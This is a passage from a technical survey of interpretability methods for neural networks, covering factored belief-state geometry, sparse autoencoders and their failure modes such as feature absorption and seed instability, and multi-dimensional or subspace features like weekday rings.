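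For each token x, a matrix T_x gives the probability of moving from one state to another while emitting x. If the observer's belief is the row vector η, then after seeing x it becomes ηT_x, rescaled so that its entries sum to 1. Now suppose that the process consists of N factors, each with its own hidden state. Shai and colleagues call it conditionally independent if, for every token,

T_x = T_x,1 ⊗ T_x,2 ⊗ … ⊗ T_x,N

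The symbol ⊗ is the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix or vector by every entry of the other. For two factors it has the property that

(η₁ ⊗ η₂)(T_x,1 ⊗ T_x,2) = η₁T_x,1 ⊗ η₂T_x,2

so an observer whose beliefs about the factors start out independent can update each belief separately and lose nothing.

Take two factors with two states each, and let the beliefs be (p, 1 − p) and (q, 1 − q). The joint belief has four entries: pq, p(1 − q), (1 − p)q and (1 − p)(1 − q). They sum to 1, so as a set of points the joint beliefs vary in three dimensions. But p and q determine all four entries, and storing p and q separately takes only two dimensions. In general, for factors with d₁, …, d_N states,

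joint: d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N − 1 dimensions

factored: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1) dimensions

The joint representation needs one dimension fewer than the number of combinations of states, because the probabilities sum to 1. The factored representation needs dimensions only for the states of each factor, but it can't store correlations between factors. If an observer knows only that two two-state factors are in the same state, the joint belief is (½, 0, 0, ½). The separate beliefs are both (½, ½), and multiplying them gives ¼ for every combination, which loses the fact that the states match.

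Shai and colleagues combined five factors, each with a three-dimensional state. Three emit one of three symbols at each step, and two emit one of four. Every combination of symbols has its own token, which gives 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens, plus one that marks the start of a sequence. The transformer received only arbitrary token numbers, which didn't show that a token stood for five symbols. The joint geometry would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and the factored geometry in 5 × 2 = 10.

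After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the activations. By the same measure, the factored geometry would need 10 dimensions, and the joint geometry would need 135 rather than 242. The main network's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few to hold the full joint geometry, but a network with 480 dimensions gave similar results. The factors also occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces. When the researchers varied one factor at a time, the dimensions needed for the five factors added up to 14, while all the data together needed 12. The two numbers would be equal if the subspaces had no directions in common.

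The network also learned factors that depend on one another. In a second experiment, the five factors formed a chain in which each factor's symbol influenced how the next one behaved, and the activations again settled at about 10 dimensions. The factors are correlated in these data, but each token reveals all five symbols, so the beliefs about each factor can be updated separately. The relevant condition is therefore that the factors are independent given the tokens seen so far, which is weaker than zero total correlation across the whole dataset.

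A third experiment used data that don't factor, because the process sometimes replaced a token with a random one. An observer can't tell whether a given token is genuine. Since a genuine token carries information about all five factors, this uncertainty makes the observer's beliefs about different factors correlated. At every noise level up to 50 per cent, the networks compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they gradually spread into further dimensions and made better predictions. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias towards factoring. The order of events fits that view, but it could also arise if networks learn the strongest regularities first and the weaker correlations between factors later.

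Recurrent networks also came closer to the factored geometry than to the joint one, though less clearly. One with 64 dimensions used about 16 of them.

### From synthetic data to language models

These experiments show that training on next-token prediction can produce separate subspaces without labels. Shai and colleagues used the known factors to locate those subspaces, so the experiments don't show that researchers could find them without labels, which they say will require new tools. They measured the geometry of the activations rather than the effects of changing them, so the experiments don't test selectivity or disjointness. The data also don't settle whether the subspaces hold each factor's belief state or only the probabilities of its next symbol, because the two correspond one-to-one and so contain the same information.

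In ordinary text, a word doesn't reveal the current output of every hidden factor behind it, and the number of factors is unknown. Shai and colleagues argue that factoring benefits large models even more, because the number of dimensions it saves grows exponentially with the number of factors. But if the subspaces are perpendicular, each three-state factor needs two dimensions of its own, so a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions could hold at most 2,048 such factors. If language has more, some of their subspaces must overlap, as in superposition.

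*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to real language. A language model wrote ordinary text while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight unrelated directions at each token. A hidden variable determined the direction; it usually stayed the same but occasionally moved to a neighbouring position on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text alone. A linear readout of its activations explained 49 per cent of the variance in an ideal observer's beliefs and identified the current direction 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the ideal observer. When the transformer was instead trained on text in which the variable could jump to any position, the readout still explained 41 per cent of the variance on the same test documents. Learning how the variable moves therefore accounts for only a small part of the result,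 and most of it comes from recognising the current direction.

The transformer's average activations for the eight directions are stronger evidence that it had learned the ring. They fitted a circle better in the true order than in any of the other 2,519 possible orders, while in the control models the true order did not stand out. So belief states can form without a toy vocabulary. But the experiment had only one planted variable, so it doesn't test whether a network represents several factors separately.

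The evidence is even weaker for language models trained on natural text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched pretrained models for groups of latents whose activity forms a simplex, the triangle-like shape that belief states fill when each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. This shape can also appear when several latents merely cover different ranges of one contextual variable, so the study tested whether position in the simplex predicted anything that the best single latent did not, and whether interventions had the expected effect. Only one cluster passed both tests.

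## Sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses assumptions instead of labels. It assumes that the network represents each feature as a direction in activation space and that only a few features are active on any one input. Training searches for a large set of directions such that each activation is the sum of a few of them. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a small language model in 2023. Within a year, OpenAI had trained an SAE with 16 million candidate features on GPT-4.

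### From activations to a sparse code

The researcher first runs the network on ordinary text, often hundreds of millions of tokens, and records the activation x at one place, such as the residual stream after layer 12. The network's weights stay fixed. The SAE is a separate, much simpler network. Its encoder turns x into a code z, which has many more entries than x, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder turns z back into x̂, an approximation of x. Each entry of the code is called a latent, and the set of latents is called the dictionary.

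Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the original ReLU version as

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Each row of W_enc determines how strongly one latent responds to x, and each column of W_dec is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstructed activation. The vector b_pre is a learned centre, subtracted before encoding and added back after decoding. The loss is the squared error plus a penalty on latent use, λ‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the code's entries and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training could reduce this penalty just by making the code smaller and the directions longer, so researchers usually fix the length of every direction at 1.

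The Top-K version drops the charge and keeps only the k largest entries:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

For example, suppose the activation is x = (3, 0.4), where the 3 comes from a real feature and the 0.4 is noise. The SAE has three latents with encoder and decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), and b_pre is zero. The dot products of x with these directions are 3, 0.4 and −2.12.

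| Version | Before selection | Code z | Rebuilt x̂ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, b_enc = −0.5 for each latent | (2.5, −0.1, −2.62) | (2.5, 0, 0) | (2.5, 0) | 0.41 |
| Top-K, k = 1 | (3, 0.4, −2.12) | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0) | 0.16 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | (3, 0.4, −2.12) | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0) | 0.16 |

If λ = 1, the best bias for the ReLU version is −0.5, because (v − z)² + z is smallest at z = v − 0.5, where v is the latent's true value. The bias removes the noise, but it also shrinks the real feature from 3 to 2.5.

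The JumpReLU version in the last row avoids this shrinkage. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives each latent its own threshold θ. Values below θ become zero and values above it pass through unchanged, so the threshold determines whether a latent is active without changing its strength. The paper also replaces the ‖z‖₁ penalty with a penalty on the number of active latents, which doesn't depend on how strong they are.

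The thresholds are hard to train because, for any single input, a tiny change in θ almost never alters the loss, so the gradient is almost always zero. The loss averaged over many inputs does have a useful gradient, because a few inputs always lie close enough to the threshold to switch sides. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the gradient from those inputs. On Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as Top-K for the same number of active latents.

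In large dictionaries, many latents also stop activating altogether. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90 per cent of latents die without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7 per cent in their largest SAE by starting the encoder as a copy of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to predict the remaining error.

### What the loss rewards

These losses don't depend on what the network does with the activation afterwards. If we replaced all the layers after the one we recorded, the activations would be the same, so training would produce the same SAE. But changing a latent could then have a completely different effect on the output.

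An SAE can therefore find causally separable latents only if reconstructing activations from the network's features also gives a low training loss. The features must be sparse, so that a few suffice for each input, and linear, so that adding their directions gives the right vector. They must also combine freely, so that giving each feature its own latent results in a lower loss than giving one to each common combination.

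Suppose a network represents "red" along (1, 0) and "triangle" along (0, 1), and a text about a red triangle produces the activation (3, 4). Separate latents for the two concepts reconstruct this activation exactly, with two active entries and an L1 norm of 3 + 4 = 7. A single "red triangle" latent with the direction (0.6, 0.8) also reconstructs it exactly, with one active entry and an L1 norm of 5. The combined latent is sparser by both measures, even if later layers use colour and shape separately. Steering with it would change both concepts, so the latent isn't selective.

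The limited size of an SAE's dictionary keeps it from learning a latent for every combination of features. Covering every combination of 100 colours and 100 shapes would take 10,000 latents, compared with 200 for representing each colour and shape separately. But a large dictionary has room for the common combinations, and in the extreme case the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction becomes meaningless. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for each point in the space, but the result would be uninformative.

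Researchers also often choose which latents to steer or ablate by observing which ones have activity that correlates with some behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that such observations generally don't determine the effect of the intervention. If an edit moves the activation in a direction along which activations never vary across the observed prompts, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

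In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B completes the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent ranked first by observation barely changed this probability. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter of the size. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their results, but the pattern held across four pairs of models and SAEs. Predictions based on the network's gradients, the local slopes of its output, gave the right sign for 91 to 97 per cent of single-latent ablations that had any effect, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for predictions from a linear probe.

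### Splitting and absorption

Bricken and colleagues noticed in 2023 that broad latents split into narrower ones as the dictionary grows, and called this feature splitting. A small SAE might have one latent for punctuation. A larger one might have separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, and none for punctuation in general, even if the network uses the general category. To change that category, a researcher would first have to find all the separate latents.

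In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues measured splitting with a simple task, recognising the first letter of a word. They trained a classifier on the best latent for each letter, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split when an extra latent raised the classifier's F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) by more than 0.03. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, the letter L had split into one latent for lower-case l and one for capital L. They consider splits like this fairly harmless because both pieces are easy to identify.

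Chanin and colleagues found a less visible problem in the same SAEs, where a narrow latent had absorbed a more general feature. One latent appeared to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on the word "short". Another latent, which responded to various spellings of "short", activated instead. Its direction overlapped with the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as the main latent's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. When they ablated latents one at a time, this one had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". The effect disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" part of its direction.

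Chanin and colleagues demonstrated the cause in a toy experiment. They created activations from four features with perpendicular directions and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. Then they made feature 1 occur only with feature 0, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". The latent for feature 0 now stayed silent whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 added both directions. This lowers the loss, which penalizes the sum of the latents' strengths, and still reconstructs the activation exactly. Two latents with a strength of 1 each add up to 2, while one latent pointing along the sum of the two directions needs a strength of only 1.41. Unlike the "red triangle" latent, this combined latent doesn't increase the number of latents needed, because the SAE needs one for feature 1 anyway.

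Absorption undermines interventions in two ways. Ablating the "starts with S" latent leaves the model's information about the first letter of "short" in place, so the latent doesn't fully control its concept. Ablating the "short" latent removes the word's spelling along with whatever else it represents, so that latent isn't selective. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly released ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, since it includes only cases where none of the main latents activate and a single other latent dominates.

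The Matryoshka SAE, named after the nesting dolls, is the best-tested remedy. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and require several nested groups to rebuild the activation on their own:

loss = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

Here x̂_m uses only the first m latents, and in the main experiment m took the values 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The loss also includes a small term against dead latents. If the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent isn't, silencing it on "short" increases the smallest group's error. The early latents therefore have to cover their whole category.

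With 40 active latents per token on Gemma 2 2B, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard SAE. It needed one latent per first letter instead of three. It also did better on tests of removing one concept without disturbing others, which bear directly on selectivity. However, it explained 70 per cent of the variance in the activations instead of 72 and took about 50 per cent longer to train. A more recent proposal, *C²R* (2026), attributes splitting and absorption to ordinary sparsity terms being applied to each input separately, and adds a penalty that encourages a consistent choice of latents across a batch.

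### Latents that change with size and seed

Leask and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs of different sizes to test whether SAEs find a network's own units. If they did, a larger dictionary would add the missing units and leave the others unchanged. According to Bussmann and colleagues, when the dictionary was doubled, only a third of the latents in the larger SAE stood for new concepts, and the rest represented the old concepts more sparsely.

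SAE latents can also be divided into smaller parts. A meta-SAE is a second SAE trained on the decoder directions of the first. Chanin and colleagues describe one that split a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Leask and colleagues concluded that SAEs don't find canonical units, meaning a single correct set of parts. What counts as one feature then depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

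The latents an SAE learns also depend on the random seed, which sets its starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data with different seeds. For a dictionary of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only about 30 per cent of the latents appeared in both runs. Researchers usually count two latents as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions is at least about 0.7, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

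The share of latents that reappear across training runs depends heavily on the settings. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 Top-K SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but most latents reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64 per cent of latents were stable with 64 active at a time, 56 per cent with 128, and almost none with 256.

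Gerasimov and colleagues found that ablating unstable latents had a far smaller effect than ablating stable ones on both the rebuilt activations and the model's predictions. This was true even though they ablated four unstable latents for every stable one, to make up for unstable latents being active less often. Unstable latents also tended to track superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in the automatically written descriptions of 38.9 per cent of them, compared with 11.3 per cent of stable latents.

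As a group, however, the unstable latents covered much the same part of activation space in every run. This resembles the rotation problem for normally distributed factors, where the data determine the space the factors fill but not the axes. If the cause is the same, the reproducible unit would be a group of latents rather than a single latent. The evidence is suggestive, but the shared region isn't very specific, since the unstable latents spread over roughly 60 per cent of the available dimensions.

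Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the latents from several runs and used those that reappeared most often to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as a standard SAE. *Aligned Training* (2026) ties the encoder more closely to the decoder and also reports better agreement between seeds. An earlier remedy, archetypal SAEs, builds directions from examples in the data. *Aligned Training* argues that these SAEs appeared stable because the runs shared the same initialization.

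Agreement between runs is still limited evidence that the latents are the network's own features. Every run minimises the same loss, and absorption lowers that loss, so we should expect absorption to recur across seeds.

### What the code leaves out

Even the largest SAEs leave part of the activation unexplained. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with their 16-million-latent SAE's reconstructions, the model's predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scores 98.2 per cent on a more common measure, which compares the damage to predictions with the damage from setting the whole residual stream to zero. Zeroing the stream is so damaging that almost any reconstruction scores well on this measure.

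Adding more latents may not eliminate the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the error as a function of dictionary size and the number of active latents, and it fitted much better when they included a minimum error that remains at any dictionary size. With 32 active latents, this minimum is about 20 per cent of the variance. They suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise.

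Engels and colleagues (2024) studied this reconstruction error, which they called the dark matter of SAEs. A linear function of the activation predicted about half of the error vector, and the passages that larger SAEs reconstructed poorly were mostly the same ones that smaller SAEs did. The half that was not linearly predictable seemed to contain fewer features that a larger SAE could still learn than the predictable half did.

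When researchers intervene on latents, they usually add the reconstruction error back in so that the imperfect reconstruction doesn't itself disrupt the network. But if the error also carries information about the concept a latent represents, ablating the latent won't remove that information.

The encoder's architecture also limits what an SAE can find. A ReLU latent computes one weighted sum, so it is active only on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a network stores temperature along a single direction, with cold, mild and hot at increasing distances. One ReLU latent can pick out hot, but none can pick out mild alone, because any boundary that separates mild from cold puts hot on the same side as mild. A Top-K encoder compares latents with each other and can draw more complicated boundaries, but it uses the same number of latents on every input, whether the concepts present need one dimension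 or several.

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur et al., 2025) showed that such differences determine which concepts an SAE recovers, in both artificial data and real networks. SAEs missed concepts that no flat boundary could separate from the rest, and concepts that took up different numbers of dimensions. Switching to another type of SAE exposed some concepts and hid others. The paper introduced an encoder that measures distances to learned reference points. This encoder handles both cases better, but it also builds in an assumption about how concepts are arranged.

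### Making the directions nearly perpendicular

Another approach changes the loss to favour directions that interfere less. In the triangle example, steering one feature disturbed the others because their directions overlapped. In general, if we raise latent j by δ, the readout along the direction of latent k changes by δ(d_j · d_k). Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, penalise these overlaps:

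loss = ‖x̂ − x‖/‖x‖ + λ Σ_{j<k} (d_j · d_k)²

They aim for selectivity and prove that, in a simplified linear model, the upper limit on an intervention's side effects falls as the overlaps get smaller.

Their procedure changes the language model as well as the SAE. They retrained an existing SAE with 65,536 latents with the penalty added, and inserted it halfway through Gemma 2 2B so that all information had to pass through it. They then fine-tuned the model while keeping the SAE's decoder fixed. For the test, they identified 12 latents for male first names and took 30 math word problems about men. Each time a name's latent became active, they switched it off and switched on the latent for another name. Ideally, the model would write the same solution with the new name.

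Across 3,960 such swaps, the new name appeared in 62.2 per cent of the answers without the penalty and in 74.9 per cent with the strongest one. Accuracy on the problems stayed about the same, but this is a lenient test of isolation because the name in a word problem has no bearing on its solution. The overlap between the text before and after each swap fell from 0.763 without the penalty to 0.746 and 0.730 with the two weaker penalties, but was 0.773 with the strongest. Because the researchers adapted the model to the SAE, the experiment shows that a network can be made easier to edit, but not that the original network had separable features.

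The penalty can also reduce overlap only so far. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. With 65,536 directions in that space, the Welch bound implies that the squared overlaps between one direction and all the others add up to at least 27 on average. Spread over so many latents, that is a typical overlap of only 0.02, so interference is small when few latents are active. But randomly chosen directions would have overlaps almost as low as the minimum. Low overlap may therefore make editing cleaner, but it isn't evidence that the network uses those directions.

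### Comparisons with random baselines

Random directions are a useful test of the method. If an SAE that has learned very little gets good scores, good scores are weak evidence that a trained SAE has found the network's features.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. In many settings, the latents scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained transformers. To produce these scores, a language model typically writes a description of each latent and then uses it to predict which texts activate the latent.

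Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and restricted the SAE instead, in three ways:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, and only the encoder learns.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
- A soft-frozen decoder can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

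They trained all of them on 500 million tokens and compared them with ordinary SAEs. The table gives results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 160 active latents. Probing accuracy is for the single best latent, and guessing would score 0.50. The editing test swaps selected latents between, for example, Paris and Tokyo. The model should then output Japan as the country Paris is in but still output French as its language, so the test measures selectivity for groups of latents.

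| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that the restricted SAEs match trained ones, because they use the best restricted version for each measure. In 30 comparisons across three layers of two models, the trained SAE was significantly better at explaining variance in all 30, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20.

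The soft-frozen decoder, which did best overall, is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to any other direction that training moves it toward. Even so, its editing score equals the trained SAE's, and the score fell only to 0.68 when the researchers raised the required similarity to 0.95. The test uses labels to choose which of more than 70,000 latents to swap, so many poor directions may together produce a good edit. Whether or not they do, a high editing score isn't enough to show that individual latents are the network's own features.

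Other comparisons do favour training. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used latents to match items across collections, such as biomedical vocabularies, and a trained SAE clearly beat a random dictionary of the same width and sparsity. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compared SAEs trained on a small language model with SAEs trained on a randomised copy of it, and found that their geometry differed at all ten layers tested. Both studies show that trained SAEs capture something real about the activations, but they don't show that the latents have separable effects, because neither intervened on the network.

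Metrics also differ in how well they distinguish trained SAEs from untrained ones. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), which used an image model, replacing the trained SAEs with an untrained one sharply lowered some scores, barely changed others, and raised one.

SAEs can be tested more directly on artificial data, because the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents. When all the features were equally common, a Top-K SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. A closely related type, which lets the number of active latents vary between inputs, recovered only 3 features while explaining about two thirds of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, Top-K recovered 43 per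 cent and the three other types 7 to 9 per cent, and nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Most of these SAEs failed even though the features were sparse, linear and independent of one another, which are the conditions that should suit SAEs best.

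## Features that occupy subspaces and curved surfaces

A sparse autoencoder represents each candidate feature with one number, its strength along a fixed direction. The ring of weekdays doesn't fit this form, because locating a point on the ring takes two numbers, one for each of two directions. If a network computes with such features, the part to study and change is a small subspace, or a curved surface inside one. A method that returns only single directions will split it into pieces.

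### Rings of days and months

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* turned its test for multi-dimensional features into two scores. Let f be the vector of a feature's values. We shift and rotate f, then cut its coordinates into two parts, a and b. The scores are

S(f) = min I(a; b)

M_ε(f) = max P(|v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²])

Here I(a; b) is mutual information, which is total correlation for two variables. The separability index S is the smallest value of I(a; b) over all rotations, so it is zero if some rotation splits the feature into independent parts. The mixture index M is the largest share of the feature's values that fit inside a thin band, over all directions v and offsets c. It is high when part of the feature is often absent. With ε = 0.1, M is at least 0.5 for two features on perpendicular axes if exactly one is active at a time, each half the time.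 For points spread evenly around a circle, M is about 0.22. A feature is hard to split when S is high and M is low.

The researchers used an SAE to find candidates. Two latents could cover the plane of a ring, but both would have to be active for most points, which the sparsity penalty discourages. An SAE therefore tends to learn many overlapping latents in the same plane. The researchers grouped the latents of a GPT-2 SAE into 1,000 clusters by the similarity of their directions, then rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time. When they ranked the clusters by the two scores combined, the rings of weekdays, months and years came 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively. The researchers could not explain why they found so few other interpretable features.

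Both scores are statistical, so the researchers also intervened. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and found the plane where the activation for "Monday" lay on a ring. They moved the point to another day and set everything outside the plane to its average over the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they tried points inside and outside the ring, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle. The plane from the SAE cluster worked nearly as well as one fitted with labels. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer scored higher than the old one by an average of 2.01 with the SAE plane and 2.58 with the fitted one.

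The experiment erased the rest of the activation at that token, so it shows that the plane holds enough information to determine the day. It doesn't show selectivity, which would require that changing the plane not affect other concepts. A ring may also play no part in a given task. GPT-2 has a clear ring of weekdays but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday prompts correctly, compared with 31 for Mistral.

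### Features coded by magnitude

A ring lies in a plane that a linear function can pick out. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes features that have no such subspace, the "onion" representations of small recurrent networks. The networks read up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, into a single vector and then had to reproduce them in order.

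Suppose there are only two symbols, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and the network stores the first token at full size, the second at a tenth and the third at a hundredth. The string ABA becomes

(1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0.01, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

The network reads the sequence back by outputting the symbol with the largest coordinate, A, and subtracting it. That leaves (0.01, 0.1), where B is now the largest. Subtracting B leaves the final A. The symbol A points in the same direction wherever it occurs, so no direction or plane is specific to the second position. Only a symbol's size encodes its position, much as place value does for the digits of a decimal number. We can still edit the second token by adding 0.1 × (A − B), which gives (1.11, 0), the code for AAA.

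Csordás and colleagues trained an intervention of this form, with a learned vector for each symbol and a learned scale for each position. They compared it both with copying a linear subspace for each position and with copying one for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The table shows how often each intervention produced the intended string.

| Intervention | 64 dimensions | 128 dimensions | 1,024 dimensions |
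|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace per position | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Subspace per pair | 0.01 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Scaled symbol vectors | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

In the 64-dimensional network, only the scaled intervention works. Separate directions for 30 symbols in nine positions would need 270 directions in 64 dimensions, while the magnitude code needs only 30. The last column shows that the scaled intervention also succeeds in the largest network, even though that network gives each position its own subspace, so a successful edit is not enough to identify the code. The evidence for a magnitude code in the small networks therefore comes from the failure of the linear alternatives as much as from the 87 per cent.

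An onion code suits tasks in which a network reads tokens back in a fixed order, but Csordás and colleagues doubt that it could serve as general storage. They found it only in small recurrent networks and did not test transformers. If it occurs elsewhere, methods that search for linear subspaces, including the two described below, will miss it.

### Splitting the space into independent parts

Statisticians had already extended independent component analysis from single factors to groups of factors. Their method, independent subspace analysis, allows dependence between factors only within the same group. Hyvärinen and Hoyer applied it to natural images in 2000. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) recount in *Structuring Sparsity* that the resulting subspaces behaved like the complex cells of the visual cortex, which respond to an edge regardless of its exact position. The size of each subspace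 had to be chosen beforehand.

In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) look for groups of features inside a trained network and let the data determine the groups' sizes. They start from features that are mutually exclusive. If the previous token is "the", it can't be any other token, so the features for all possible previous tokens form a group with at most one active member. These features never interfere with one another, so a network can give them overlapping directions with little harm. Features from different groups can be active together, so the network benefits from keeping the groups perpendicular.

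They tested this reasoning on the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, using two groups of 20 features and only 12 dimensions. In each input, each group had a 75 per cent chance of having one active feature and otherwise had none. After training, feature directions overlapped within each group, but every direction in one group was perpendicular to every direction in the other. The separation weakened when each group was active only a quarter of the time, because features from different groups were then rarely active together.

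Their method, neighbour distance minimisation, has to find these subspaces from the activations h alone. It learns an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects the space without changing distances, and cuts the rotated activation Rh into S blocks of coordinates. Training adjusts R to minimise

loss = (1/N) Σ_s Σ_n dist(ĥ_n⁽ˢ⁾, ĥ_n*⁽ˢ⁾)

where ĥ_n⁽ˢ⁾ is block s of activation n, and n* is the activation closest to n within that block. If a block contains a single group, its points lie on a few lines, one per feature, and each point has a close neighbour. If a block mixes directions from two groups, its points spread over the areas between the lines and the distances grow.

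Lowering these distances also tends to lower the total correlation between blocks. In the earlier example, the brightness and size of N discs fill a square with sides of length 1. The average distance from one disc's brightness to the nearest other disc's brightness is about 1/(2N), and the same is true for size. If we rotate the square by 45 degrees, each new coordinate covers a range of 1.41, and the average distance rises to about 1.41/(2N). The entropy of each coordinate, measured relative to a uniform distribution over one unit, also rises from 0 to 0.22 bits. Rotation leaves the joint entropy at 0, so the total correlation rises from 0 to 0.22 + 0.22 − 0 = 0.44 bits.

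This is a heuristic argument. Entropy depends on the logarithm of the distances, but Huang and Hahn minimise the distances themselves because taking the logarithm didn't help in early trials. Subspaces with large values therefore count for more in the loss than they do in the total correlation. Like independent component analysis, the method can't separate normally distributed factors with equal variance.

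A separate step determines the block sizes. Huang and Hahn begin with small blocks of equal size and train R for a while. They then estimate the mutual information between each pair of blocks, divide it by the number of dimensions in the pair, and merge the pairs that score above a threshold. They repeat the training and merging until no pair exceeds the threshold. For example, if two blocks each held one coordinate of the weekday ring, no rotation could make them independent, so this step should merge them.

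In the toy network with two groups, the method started with six two-dimensional blocks and ended with two six-dimensional blocks, each holding one group. In another network with four groups, pairs of blocks that held the same group scored about 0.5, while all other pairs scored below 0.03. With 160 or 400 features, the result was close but imperfect because training sometimes stalled before R had separated the groups.

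### Interventions on the independent subspaces

A low total correlation doesn't show how later layers use each subspace, so Huang and Hahn tested the subspaces on two tasks whose computation in GPT-2 Small researchers had already traced. In one, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the other, it completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Huang and Hahn changed one piece of information in the prompt, such as the starting year, and copied the values in one subspace at a time from the changed run into the original. If the subspaces match the network's own variables, nearly all the effect should come from one of them.

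In the task about years, copying one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the probability of a valid answer by 29.7 percentage points. The next most effective of the 13 subspaces lowered it by 5.4 points.

They summarised five such tests with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every subspace has the same effect and close to 1 when a single subspace has the entire effect. Because a very large subspace could produce a high score just by containing everything, they also calculated the coefficient per dimension and per unit of variance, then averaged all three versions. Neighbour distance minimisation scored 0.71, subspaces built from clusters of SAE latents 0.56, the better of two versions of principal component analysis 0.38, and a random rotation 0.21.

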